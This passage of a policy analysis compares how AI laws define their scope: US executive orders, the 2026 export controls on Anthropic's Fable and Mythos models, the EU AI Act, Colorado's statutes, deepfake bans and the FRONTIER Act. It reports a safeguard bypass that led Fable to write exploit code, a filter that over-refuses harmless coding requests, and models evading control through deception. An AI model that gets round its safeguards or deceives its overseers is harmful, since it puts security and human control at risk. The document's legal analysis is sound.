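- have "at least tens of billions of parameters";
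- be usable in a wide range of contexts; and
- show high performance, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery of flaws; and evading human control by deception.

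| | 2023 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading control and similar risks | Cyberattacks |
| Minimum size | Tens of billions of parameters | None |
| Must be general | Yes | No |
| Ability that easy changes would bring out | Counts | Unspecified |
| Safeguards against misuse | Don't remove a model from the definition | Unspecified |
| Test | None in the definition | Classified benchmark |

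A model had to meet all the 2023 conditions, so the size floor excluded small models however dangerous they were. It would have excluded the start-up's hacking model, with 7 billion parameters, and the drug-discovery software that suggested nerve agents in 2022, which was also too specialised. The largest version of ESM3, the protein model, has 98 billion parameters and passes the floor, but the conditions would still have excluded it because it was trained on proteins instead of broad data.

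The parameter floor would have excluded increasingly capable models each year. If the model size needed for a dangerous ability fell tenfold a year, the rate Puri measured on general benchmarks, an ability that first needed 200 billion parameters would need only 2 billion two years later, too few to meet the definition. It is also unclear whether a model with 14 billion parameters counts as having "tens of billions".

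The 2023 definition was better than the 2026 one in several ways. It was public, it included biology, and it covered models that could easily be modified to bring out a dangerous ability. It also explicitly included models whose developers had added safeguards. But reporting always depended on provisional compute thresholds instead of this definition, so a company could decide whether to report without measuring any dangerous ability.

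### Why the government restricted Fable

The administration restricted two models by other means ten days after signing the 2026 order, and seven weeks before the order's benchmark was due. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

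On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

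The most detailed account of the cause comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how the episode looked. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern. A later Anthropic post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to prompt Fable that got past its safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

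Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. Foreign users kept access to all of those models.

The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. By then the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

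#### No published definition

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter required a licence for two named models. It cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries including Russia and China, although the letter's restriction applied to almost all foreigners. The export-control list had no category for model weights that Commerce could have used, because the administration had rescinded in May 2025 the rule that would have created one.

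No published definition therefore seems to have governed the decision. The 2026 order didn't supply one, because its benchmark didn't exist yet and the order disclaims any power to require licences. It was even doubtful that the government was controlling an "export", because a user who sends Fable a question never receives the model itself. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, partly on that ground.

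Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Secretary in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the worrying ability was unique to this model, whether the department had tested others against the same standard, and how developers could tell if their own models might be next. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that officials had already asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The Economist thought the government seemed to be making up rules "on the fly".

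#### Whether it was a mistake

Restricting Fable was over-inclusive if the government was worried about the behaviour in the Amazon report, because Haiku, a small model that remained on sale, could do the same thing. The government had a better case if it was worried about the ability that Fable's filters restrict. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Haiku has no comparable ability that a bypass could unlock, so the same output could be a more alarming sign when it comes from Fable. Anthropic responds that the technique exposed none of that ability and that nobody had found a general way around the filters.

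The same difficulty will arise with the 2026 benchmark. If the NSA tests models with their safeguards on, Fable might fall below a threshold that Mythos exceeds, although the two are the same model underneath. If it tests them with safeguards off, both are covered, however good the developer's filters are. Testing with safeguards off is safer, and both the 2023 definition and the European Commission's guidelines take that approach. The order doesn't specify which method to use, and if the NSA has chosen one, outsiders don't know which.

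Anthropic, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed a common way of scoring such bypasses. The criteria are how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools (including weaker models), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. A public scale like this would have given the Commerce Department something to cite in June, or a reason not to act. But it scores individual bypasses and doesn't settle which models are dangerous enough to need filters.

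## Rules attached to use: credit scores, spreadsheets and fake nude images

Use-based rules apply to a system because of what people use it for, however small or weak it is. A short formula can get the same legal treatment as a neural network. These rules mostly address harms such as unfair refusals of loans or jobs, rather than the catastrophes that frontier-model laws address. But they cover many small specialised systems, and legislators have struggled to exclude the trivial ones.

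### Europe's high-risk list

An AI system can be "high-risk" under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a regulated product or a safety component of one, or it can have a use listed in Annex III. The annex groups these uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits (which include credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), only the specific uses listed within these areas count. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it under certain conditions. It does not include protein design, regardless of what the proteins do.

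Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. For the Annex III uses, these duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act that summer, postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A bank that launches a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore keep using it indefinitely without having to meet these requirements.

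The developer's intended purpose determines whether a system is on the high-risk list. The developer has to work out whether the system is listed before selling it or putting it into service, so developers of specialised systems can find out early. Adding a person who signs off on each decision doesn't take a system off the list. In the Commission's view, human oversight can't be a reason to avoid the high-risk label because it is one of the duties that come with it.

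Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the draft guidelines came out on 19 May 2026, with comments open until 23 June. They aren't binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach.

### Exceptions for minor tasks

A list of uses is likely to include harmless tools that merely help with a listed activity. Article 6(3) of the Act tries to exempt them. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing decisions. A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. In recruitment, they might work like this:

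- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning application letters into a table.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already finished, such as tidying the wording of a letter a manager has written.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. An example is a check that flags unusual hiring decisions after the fact.
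- It performs a preparatory task, such as translating applicants' certificates before a recruiter reads them.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work, economic situation or behaviour. A program that puts each applicant's past jobs in a table would usually be exempt. If it also labels some applicants as likely to leave within a year, it is high-risk.

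The profiling rule can be over-inclusive, though it is easy to justify because predictions about people cause most of the concern. Suppose a recruitment tool uses applicants' addresses and past replies to predict what time of day they would prefer for an interview. Scheduling is a procedural task, and an applicant can correct a bad guess with one email. But the tool predicts a personal preference from personal data, so it arguably profiles people, which would rule out the exception.

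Developers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that seem harmless on their own. If one module reads payslips, another calculates a ratio and a third ranks the applicants, the Commission would assess the three together. The same applies to AI agents that work together towards a listed purpose. Only parts that are genuinely separable and don't feed into the decision can remain exempt.

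The developer decides whether an exception applies, but must write down the reasons, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask. The 2026 amendments kept the duty to register but shortened the form. These requirements seem reasonable for a tool in a sensitive area, though a two-person firm with a tool that translates certificates may disagree.

### A credit score from a simple formula

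Suppose a lender estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, using only the number of payments the applicant missed in the past year (*m*) and the number of years in the current job (*y*):

*z* = −2 + 0.8*m* − 0.1*y*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The second line turns *z* into a probability between 0 and 1. An applicant with one missed payment and four years in the job has *z* = −1.6 and an estimated 17% chance of default. Without the missed payment, the estimate is 8%. A lender that refuses everyone above 15% would therefore reject this applicant because of one missed payment.

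If a computer finds the three numbers in the first line by fitting them to past loans, the method is called logistic regression. Fitting them to 50,000 loans, with 1,000 passes through the records, takes roughly 600 million operations, which a phone can do in about a second. Europe's compute threshold for general-purpose models is more than 100 trillion times higher.

#### Whether the formula is an AI system

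The high-risk list applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. If the lender's staff chose the three numbers themselves, the formula is probably outside the definition, because one of the Act's recitals excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

If a computer fitted the numbers to past loans, the answer is much less clear. The Commission's separate guidelines on the definition of an AI system, published in February 2025, accept that some simple methods can infer, but exclude those that don't go beyond "basic data processing". They give linear and logistic regression as examples, and treat long-established use as a sign that a method belongs in this group. They also exclude simple predictions that a basic statistical rule could match, such as forecasting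 a price from its past average. Lenders have used logistic regression for decades, so on this reading the formula isn't an AI system and the high-risk list doesn't apply to it.

There is a reasonable case against that reading. The passage on regression is about mathematical optimisation, whereas the lender is judging a person. The same guidelines treat learning from labelled examples as a typical form of inference, and a record of which borrowers repaid is a set of labelled examples. The Act also names credit scores. The law firm William Fry reports that the 2026 draft expressly includes credit-scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages, and it would be odd for the draft to leave out one of the most common ways of building them.

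The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, but the first is closer to the wording of the 2025 guidelines, and neither set of guidelines binds a court. The lender also cannot settle the question by arguing about how much training took place, because the Act has a rule, reworded in 2026, for high-risk systems developed without training a model on data.

#### Whether its use is high-risk

If the formula is an AI system, the rules clearly cover it, because evaluating a person's creditworthiness is on the list. None of the exceptions can apply, since predicting someone's financial behaviour from personal data is profiling. That remains true even though the lender might call the calculation a narrow task or preparation for a loan officer's decision.

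Whether the rules apply therefore depends mostly on the definition of an AI system, which follows technique more closely than harm. A lender could add the applicant's postcode to the formula and disadvantage a whole neighbourhood as effectively as a neural network would. If regression is exempt, lenders also have a reason to prefer it. That might be acceptable for a formula with three numbers, since anyone can see what they do, but a formula with 200 inputs would be much harder to understand and could qualify for the same exemption.

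A small change in purpose can also change whether a system is high-risk. A system that assesses only companies isn't high-risk. The Commission's draft extends this exemption to checks on the finances of an owner who plans to back a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. Under the draft, the formula above would be high-risk if the lender used it for the owner's car loan, but a separate copy used only for owners backing company loans would not be. Those owners may still lose their homes if the company fails.

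The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists fraud detection as an exception to the entry on credit scores. A fraud detector that wrongly flags an honest applicant can lead a lender to refuse a loan, just as a poor score can. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, highlights the scope of this exception as a question for the financial sector.

### Colorado's list of exempt tools

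Colorado tried to prevent this kind of over-inclusion by naming the tools it didn't want to regulate. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about a person, meaning one that concerned education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers and the organisations using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

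The act exempted 18 technologies from its high-risk category, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, databases, firewalls and AI-enabled video games. But any of them lost the exemption if, when used, it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one.

That condition repeats the definition of a high-risk system almost word for word, so the exemption had no effect. A spreadsheet that played no part in a consequential decision was never high-risk, and one that did play a part lost its exemption. In logical notation, if *H* means that a system makes or substantially influences such a decision, and *L* that it is on the list, the act covered

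*H* and not (*L* and not *H*)

which is the same as *H*. The list could be deleted without changing which systems the act covered.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024), an earlier committee text that listed 14 technologies, already included the condition, so it wasn't a late mistake. Without it, a landlord could have put a tenant-screening model in a spreadsheet and claimed the exemption. Perhaps the list was meant to reassure companies that ordinary uses of ordinary software were safe.

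A careful lawyer might still have had doubts, because an output was a substantial factor if an AI system generated it, it assisted in the decision and it could alter the outcome. If an employer used an AI spell-checker to count the spelling mistakes in cover letters and rejected every applicant with more than three, the count would have met all three conditions and the spell-checker would have been a high-risk system.

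Two of the act's exemptions worked. Like Europe's Article 6(3), the act left out systems intended for narrow procedural tasks and some that detect patterns in past decisions. Neither exemption had the cancelling condition or an exception for profiling.

Nobody seems to have tested the list in practice. The act was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

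#### The 2026 replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to "automated decision-making technology", whether or not it counts as AI. The term covers anything that processes personal data and uses computation to produce a score, ranking, prediction or other output that helps someone decide about a person. The lender's formula fits this description even if the staff made up the numbers in it.

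The duties apply when such a technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. This means its output is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The state's attorney general may issue rules with examples and presumptions to clarify what counts as material influence.

The new law also lists exempt technologies, but without the cancelling condition. Calculators, databases and spell-checkers are outside the definition. In the spelling example, the spell-checker would be exempt, but the software that turned the count into a rejection might not be. Spreadsheets are exempt only if they "require human analysis" and don't use machine learning, foundation models or large language models.

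The spreadsheet exemption now has an effect, but it depends on the format. The same formula is covered when it runs on a lender's website but may be exempt when a loan officer reads the result in a spreadsheet. If a computer fitted the formula to past loans, someone also has to decide whether logistic regression is machine learning, a question close to the one Europe's guidelines left open.

| How the lender scores applicants | EU AI Act | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 act |
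|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers chosen by staff, on a website | Probably not an AI system | Probably not an AI system | Covered |
| Numbers chosen by staff, in a spreadsheet that an officer interprets | Probably not an AI system | Probably not an AI system | Exempt |
| Logistic regression, on a website | Unclear; high-risk if it is an AI system | Probably covered | Covered |
| Logistic regression, in a spreadsheet that an officer interprets | Unclear; high-risk if it is an AI system | Probably covered | Depends on whether it is machine learning |
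| Neural network | High-risk | Covered | Covered |

Broad coverage matters less than it would have under the first law, because the duties are lighter. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination has gone. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to everyone. The remaining duties are mostly to give notice and a chance to object. A lender must tell applicants that it uses the technology, explain a refusal within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider. Lenders already send notices under federal credit law, and these can also satisfy the state law if they contain what it requires. A lender therefore has little extra to do if the law wrongly covers a harmless formula.

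The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that date. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May 2026 that a pending lawsuit by xAI, the developer of Grok, could delay it.

### DeepNude and its successors

The DeepNude app, which appeared in 2019, turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. According to Puri, a RAND researcher, the original app was a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight model that converts one kind of image into another. Puri also simulated mass-producing such images on ordinary hardware. Clones of the app still circulate and contribute to sexual extortion.

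No plausible size rule would cover such an app. A graphics card performing 10¹³ operations per second would need more than 300 years to reach 10²³ FLOP, and a month of training on it would use only about 1/4,000 of that compute. The app also has only one function, so it isn't general-purpose, and fake nudes aren't on the EU's high-risk list. Frontier-model laws were never meant to prevent this harm, so failing to cover it isn't a flaw in them, but the app shows how much damage a small specialised model can do without falling under any law on AI models.

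In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The act applies largely regardless of how a fake was made. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, praises the act for holding perpetrators responsible without placing unworkable restrictions on the underlying tool.

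The approach also has drawbacks. The law applies only once someone publishes an image or threatens to, so a developer can keep selling an app as long as they publish nothing themselves. The victim has to find the image first, and a copy may be on another site before the 48 hours are up.

#### Europe's ban on the tools

The EU has gone further and banned the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Neither ban depends on compute, generality or the developer's revenue.

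A developer breaks the rule if the system's intended purpose is to make such material, which would cover any DeepNude clone. A developer also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and produces the material in a foreseeable and repeatable way, without significant technical modification. A general image generator that undresses people on request would be illegal, but adding effective filters would make it legal.

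The second situation covers what a system can readily do, even if that isn't its intended purpose. It also takes safeguards into account, which the systemic-risk class does not. The difference makes sense because here a developer who removes the filters breaks the law.

The drafters tried to spare harmless systems, so the ban on fake nudes doesn't cover cartoons, clothing try-on tools that reveal nothing, medical images made with consent, or edits that merely brighten an existing picture. Developers may still build systems that can generate and alter images. Pix2pix itself should fall outside the ban, since someone would have to train it on suitable pictures before it could make fake nudes, and that training is surely a significant modification.

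The rules are harder to apply to open image models. Suppose a developer publishes one with a filter that users can switch off by deleting a line of code. If deleting that line isn't a significant modification, the developer may be responsible for what the model does without the filter. The regulation's recitals mention open-source releases and require only measures that are reasonable for the particular system, but they also require developers to account for foreseeable ways around the safeguards. Sexton's worry about unworkable restrictions carries some weight for open models, but very little for an app whose only function is to create fake nude images of people.

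The ban on use is narrower because it applies only to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is therefore probably outside it, though national criminal law may well apply. The American law could apply to a teenager who posted the picture, but not to the company that supplied the app. Europe has regulated the supply of these apps and the United States the posting of the images, and a country that wanted to protect victims properly would probably do both.

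### Where rules on use stop working

Acting late is tolerable when someone can undo the harm. Colorado's law relies on this, because a lender can correct the data and reconsider a loan it wrongly refused. But nobody can undo the release of a pathogen, and an explanation within 30 days would do little to help a power company whose network has failed. Even with fake nudes, the images may already have spread by the time the victim complains.

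A bigger difficulty is that many models have no single use. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the draft European guidelines require the developer of a multi-purpose system to describe its possible uses so that each can be assessed. The firm says developers can't rely on disclaimers or narrow descriptions to avoid the high-risk label. DLA Piper adds that many developers of general-purpose AI advertise it for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which overlap with the high-risk list. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service may not be enough to avoid the label.

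This prevents an obvious dodge, but it can also cover too much. A chatbot that most people use for recipes and homework could become a high-risk recruitment system because of one page on its developer's website. Colorado's 2026 law is more lenient. It excludes chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, as long as their terms of use forbid that use. A lender that asks such a chatbot whom to refuse would lose that protection, though the chatbot's developer probably wouldn't know.

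The AI Act deals with some of these cases by moving the developer's legal responsibilities to a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The original developer normally still has to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system should not be changed into a high-risk one. This works when a known company is adapting a product for sale, but it does nothing about a person who downloads a model and tells no one what it is for.

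Rules attached to use have the most trouble with misuse, because high-risk status mostly depends on the purpose a developer declares, and no developer would declare that a chatbot is meant for making nerve agents. Lawmakers can ban a dangerous use, as the EU has done with fake nude images, but a ban works best when a product exists mainly for that use. The software that suggested new poisons in 2022 was built for drug discovery, so a rule based only on purpose would have classed it as a medical research tool.

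Maldonado argues that rules on use should remain separate from frontier-model laws, with cross-references where they help, and worries that adding discrimination and surveillance to the frontier category would turn it into a catch-all. That seems right for credit scores, since neither a compute count nor a hacking test would help someone refused a loan. Separation is less helpful for a small biological or chemical tool, which can fall outside both sets of rules because it is too small or too narrow for the frontier laws and is built for a use that nobody wants to restrict.

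## A tiered federal bill and proposals to regulate developers instead of models

A law can also define its scope by developer. Only a few companies train the largest models, and they have accounts, addresses and legal departments, so a regulator can usually identify them. California already uses revenue to decide how strict a developer's duties are. A bill before Congress would sort developers into three tiers by revenue and spending, and one proposal would leave models out of the legal definition.

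### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties. As in California, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and the model must be general, so the bill excludes a protein-design tool whatever it can do.

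The tiers are the new part. Each one carries the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; register with the government; report regularly on risks from internal use |
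| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Have a licensed outside body assess whether its precautions are adequate, at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks only whether a developer has followed its own framework. The licensed body has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Few companies could afford this review, and the sponsors reserve it for the biggest companies. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

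Spending on AI is a better sign than revenue that a company is near the frontier. The retailer with $600 million in sales and one mediocre model has all of California's heavier duties, but the federal bill would put it in the lowest tier unless it had also spent $1 billion on AI. A laboratory that earns $100 million a year and spends $500 million on AI is in California's lighter tier, but the bill would count it as large. The spending test therefore reduces both errors, though only in deciding how heavy a developer's duties are.

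The bill would also cover growing companies sooner. California's test covers the previous calendar year, while the federal test applies on the first day of every month and covers the previous 36 months. A company that qualified as large in March would normally have to comply by the summer.

The tiers would still misclassify some developers. Because the revenue and spending conditions must both be met, a start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if its model were the most capable in the world. The spending figure also includes every kind of AI, so a carmaker that spent $4 billion on self-driving software and trained one chatbot above 10²⁶ FLOP would count as large, although nearly all its spending went on a narrow system.

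The federal bill would at least back its lowest tier with penalties of up to $1 million a day, which would apply to frontier developers of any size. New York's section on penalties mentions only large developers.

### The June draft

Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone version of part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released that broader bill as a discussion draft in June. It also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research.

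The draft had the same definition of a frontier model but set its tiers by revenue alone. A company needed more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year to count as a frontier developer, and more than $500 million to count as a large one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the lower threshold as a departure from the state laws, which set no minimum revenue for basic duties.

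That minimum would have spared small companies some paperwork but left a serious gap. The start-up with $2 billion of spending and no revenue would have had no obligations to the government, not even to report the theft of its model. The July bill closes this gap by dropping the minimum.

### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for any decision.

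This restriction fits poorly with the standard that the Under Secretary must apply. Each threshold should be at the level "best calculated" to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others. The standard covers both under-inclusion and over-inclusion, but the Under Secretary could correct only over-inclusion. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold. At the rates Epoch AI cites, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today might need only between 4 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover such a model.

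The restriction lets companies plan around a threshold that will never fall, and Congress may not want an official to bring hundreds of new firms under the law. But a rule that let the threshold fall only with long notice could give start-ups the same protection.

Raising the threshold would be slow too. The Under Secretary would have to consult the public and then wait at least 180 days after publishing the final rule. If drafting and consultation took a year, the change would take 18 months. The largest training runs have been growing about 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate they would be ten times larger by the time the new threshold applied.

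The Under Secretary might also be short of staff. The bill creates the post in its list of definitions and funds it only through the fees for registering large developers. Regulations could not extend the law to specialised systems, because the power to make them covers the bill's figures but not its definition of "foundation model".

### Emergency orders that follow copies

The bill's emergency power covers smaller models than its definition does. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary may suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it on new evidence.

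A suspension order also applies to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned, quantised and pruned ones, unless it says otherwise. It extends to any model developed after the order and trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs. Neither rule has a minimum for compute or cost. If the Secretary suspended a chatbot and its developer then distilled it into a student model with a thousandth of the compute, the student would be suspended too. New York's abandoned clause on distilled models had a $5 million floor, so it would not have covered such a student.

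Without a floor, the rule on outputs can cover harmless models. If the developer used the chatbot's old answers to train a spam filter, the order would apply to the filter too. The Secretary could exempt such systems in the order, but someone would have to think of doing so during an emergency.

The power has limits on the other side as well:

- It has to start from a frontier model. The Secretary couldn't suspend a small hacking model or a protein designer that had no connection to one.
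- A student that the developer finished training before the order escapes the rule on outputs.
- An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the model and was working alone would probably be free to distil it.

The procedure would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It looks like an improvement on how the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, since an order would have to describe the danger "with reasonable particularity". Officials could still use export controls on other grounds, such as use by a foreign military. A mistaken order would also be hard to challenge in time, because a developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing and the Secretary would have 30 more to decide. The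 restrictions on Fable lasted only 18 days.

### What states could still do

The bill would override state laws that put new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

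This matters for small and specialised models because a state might want to cover what Congress leaves out. Suppose a state required the developer of any advanced protein-design tool to publish a risk assessment and report thefts. The federal clause refers to "an AI model", not a frontier model, so it might block both duties even though the bill imposes neither.

On the risk assessment, the state could reasonably reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a danger from a smaller tool arguably isn't one. That reply is weaker for thefts, because the passage on incident reports covers safety and security incidents "involving an AI model" and isn't limited to catastrophic risk. If Congress doesn't intend this result, it could limit the whole clause to frontier models.

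The June draft would also have overridden state laws, though only for three years. The law firm DLA Piper found in its guide *US Federal* that the three frontier laws could be among them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law. The July clause covers only three subjects but has no end date.

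### Where the bill stands

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day Obernolte introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's office published another appeal, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), on 16 September.

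As of early December 2026, the bill does not seem to have moved beyond those committees. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January. A different bill could overtake it, since three senators were negotiating their own in September (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

### The case for regulating the company

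The FRONTIER Act's tiers still apply only when there is a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should start from the company instead. They reason that models and uses keep changing, while the firms at the frontier, of which they count five to ten in the United States, change slowly.

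Besides the familiar point that small models keep improving, they argue that a product may combine many models and that its danger may come from the combination. In one of their examples, a company has a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. Each looks acceptable alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. A law that assesses models one at a time could miss this danger, as could a law that ignores hundreds of small models working together.

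They also expect disputes over what counts as training compute to get worse. A company might use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. The new model's abilities would come from the old one, but it's hard to see how any count of operations could reflect that.

They think uses are no better a target for regulation. A model that learns to deceive people does so in training, and its users can't be expected to detect or fix the problem. Lists of regulated uses also tend to expand. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered AI systems with a material effect on someone's access to a job. A small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment of the site's algorithm, because the algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

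Some risks come from a company's conduct rather than from any particular model or use. A laboratory might hire a saboteur, let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or quietly abolish the committee meant to stop a dangerous release. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because the drug won't change after it leaves the factory, but a safe bank account can become unsafe overnight if the bank is badly run. AI services are more like bank accounts because their developers keep changing them and must keep defending them.

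This is a strong argument about what the duties should be. It also solves a practical problem, because a company that must report any major new ability at regular intervals doesn't need to know whether its latest update is a "new model". The FRONTIER Act leaves that question to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write criteria.

The argument is less complete about who should have the duties. The sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on "covered" AI research, which means developing models on large and diverse data to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The figure is only an illustration, but the wording still requires a judgment about generality, now for a budget instead of a model. If a company spends $700 million on chatbots and $600 million on robots, its accountants would have to decide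 whether the robots are general enough for the company to be covered.

#### A small laboratory with a dangerous tool

Suppose a university group of ten people spends $10,000 training a protein-design tool that turns out to design unusually deadly toxins. The group falls outside the sample definition both because it spends too little and because its research isn't general. Lowering the $1 billion threshold to a few thousand dollars would cover much of academic science but still miss this tool.

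Ball and Ramakrishnan state that they do not consider how to regulate "so-called narrow machine learning systems that perform specific tasks". Their examples are insurance claims, image classification and facial recognition, but the description also fits a protein-design model.

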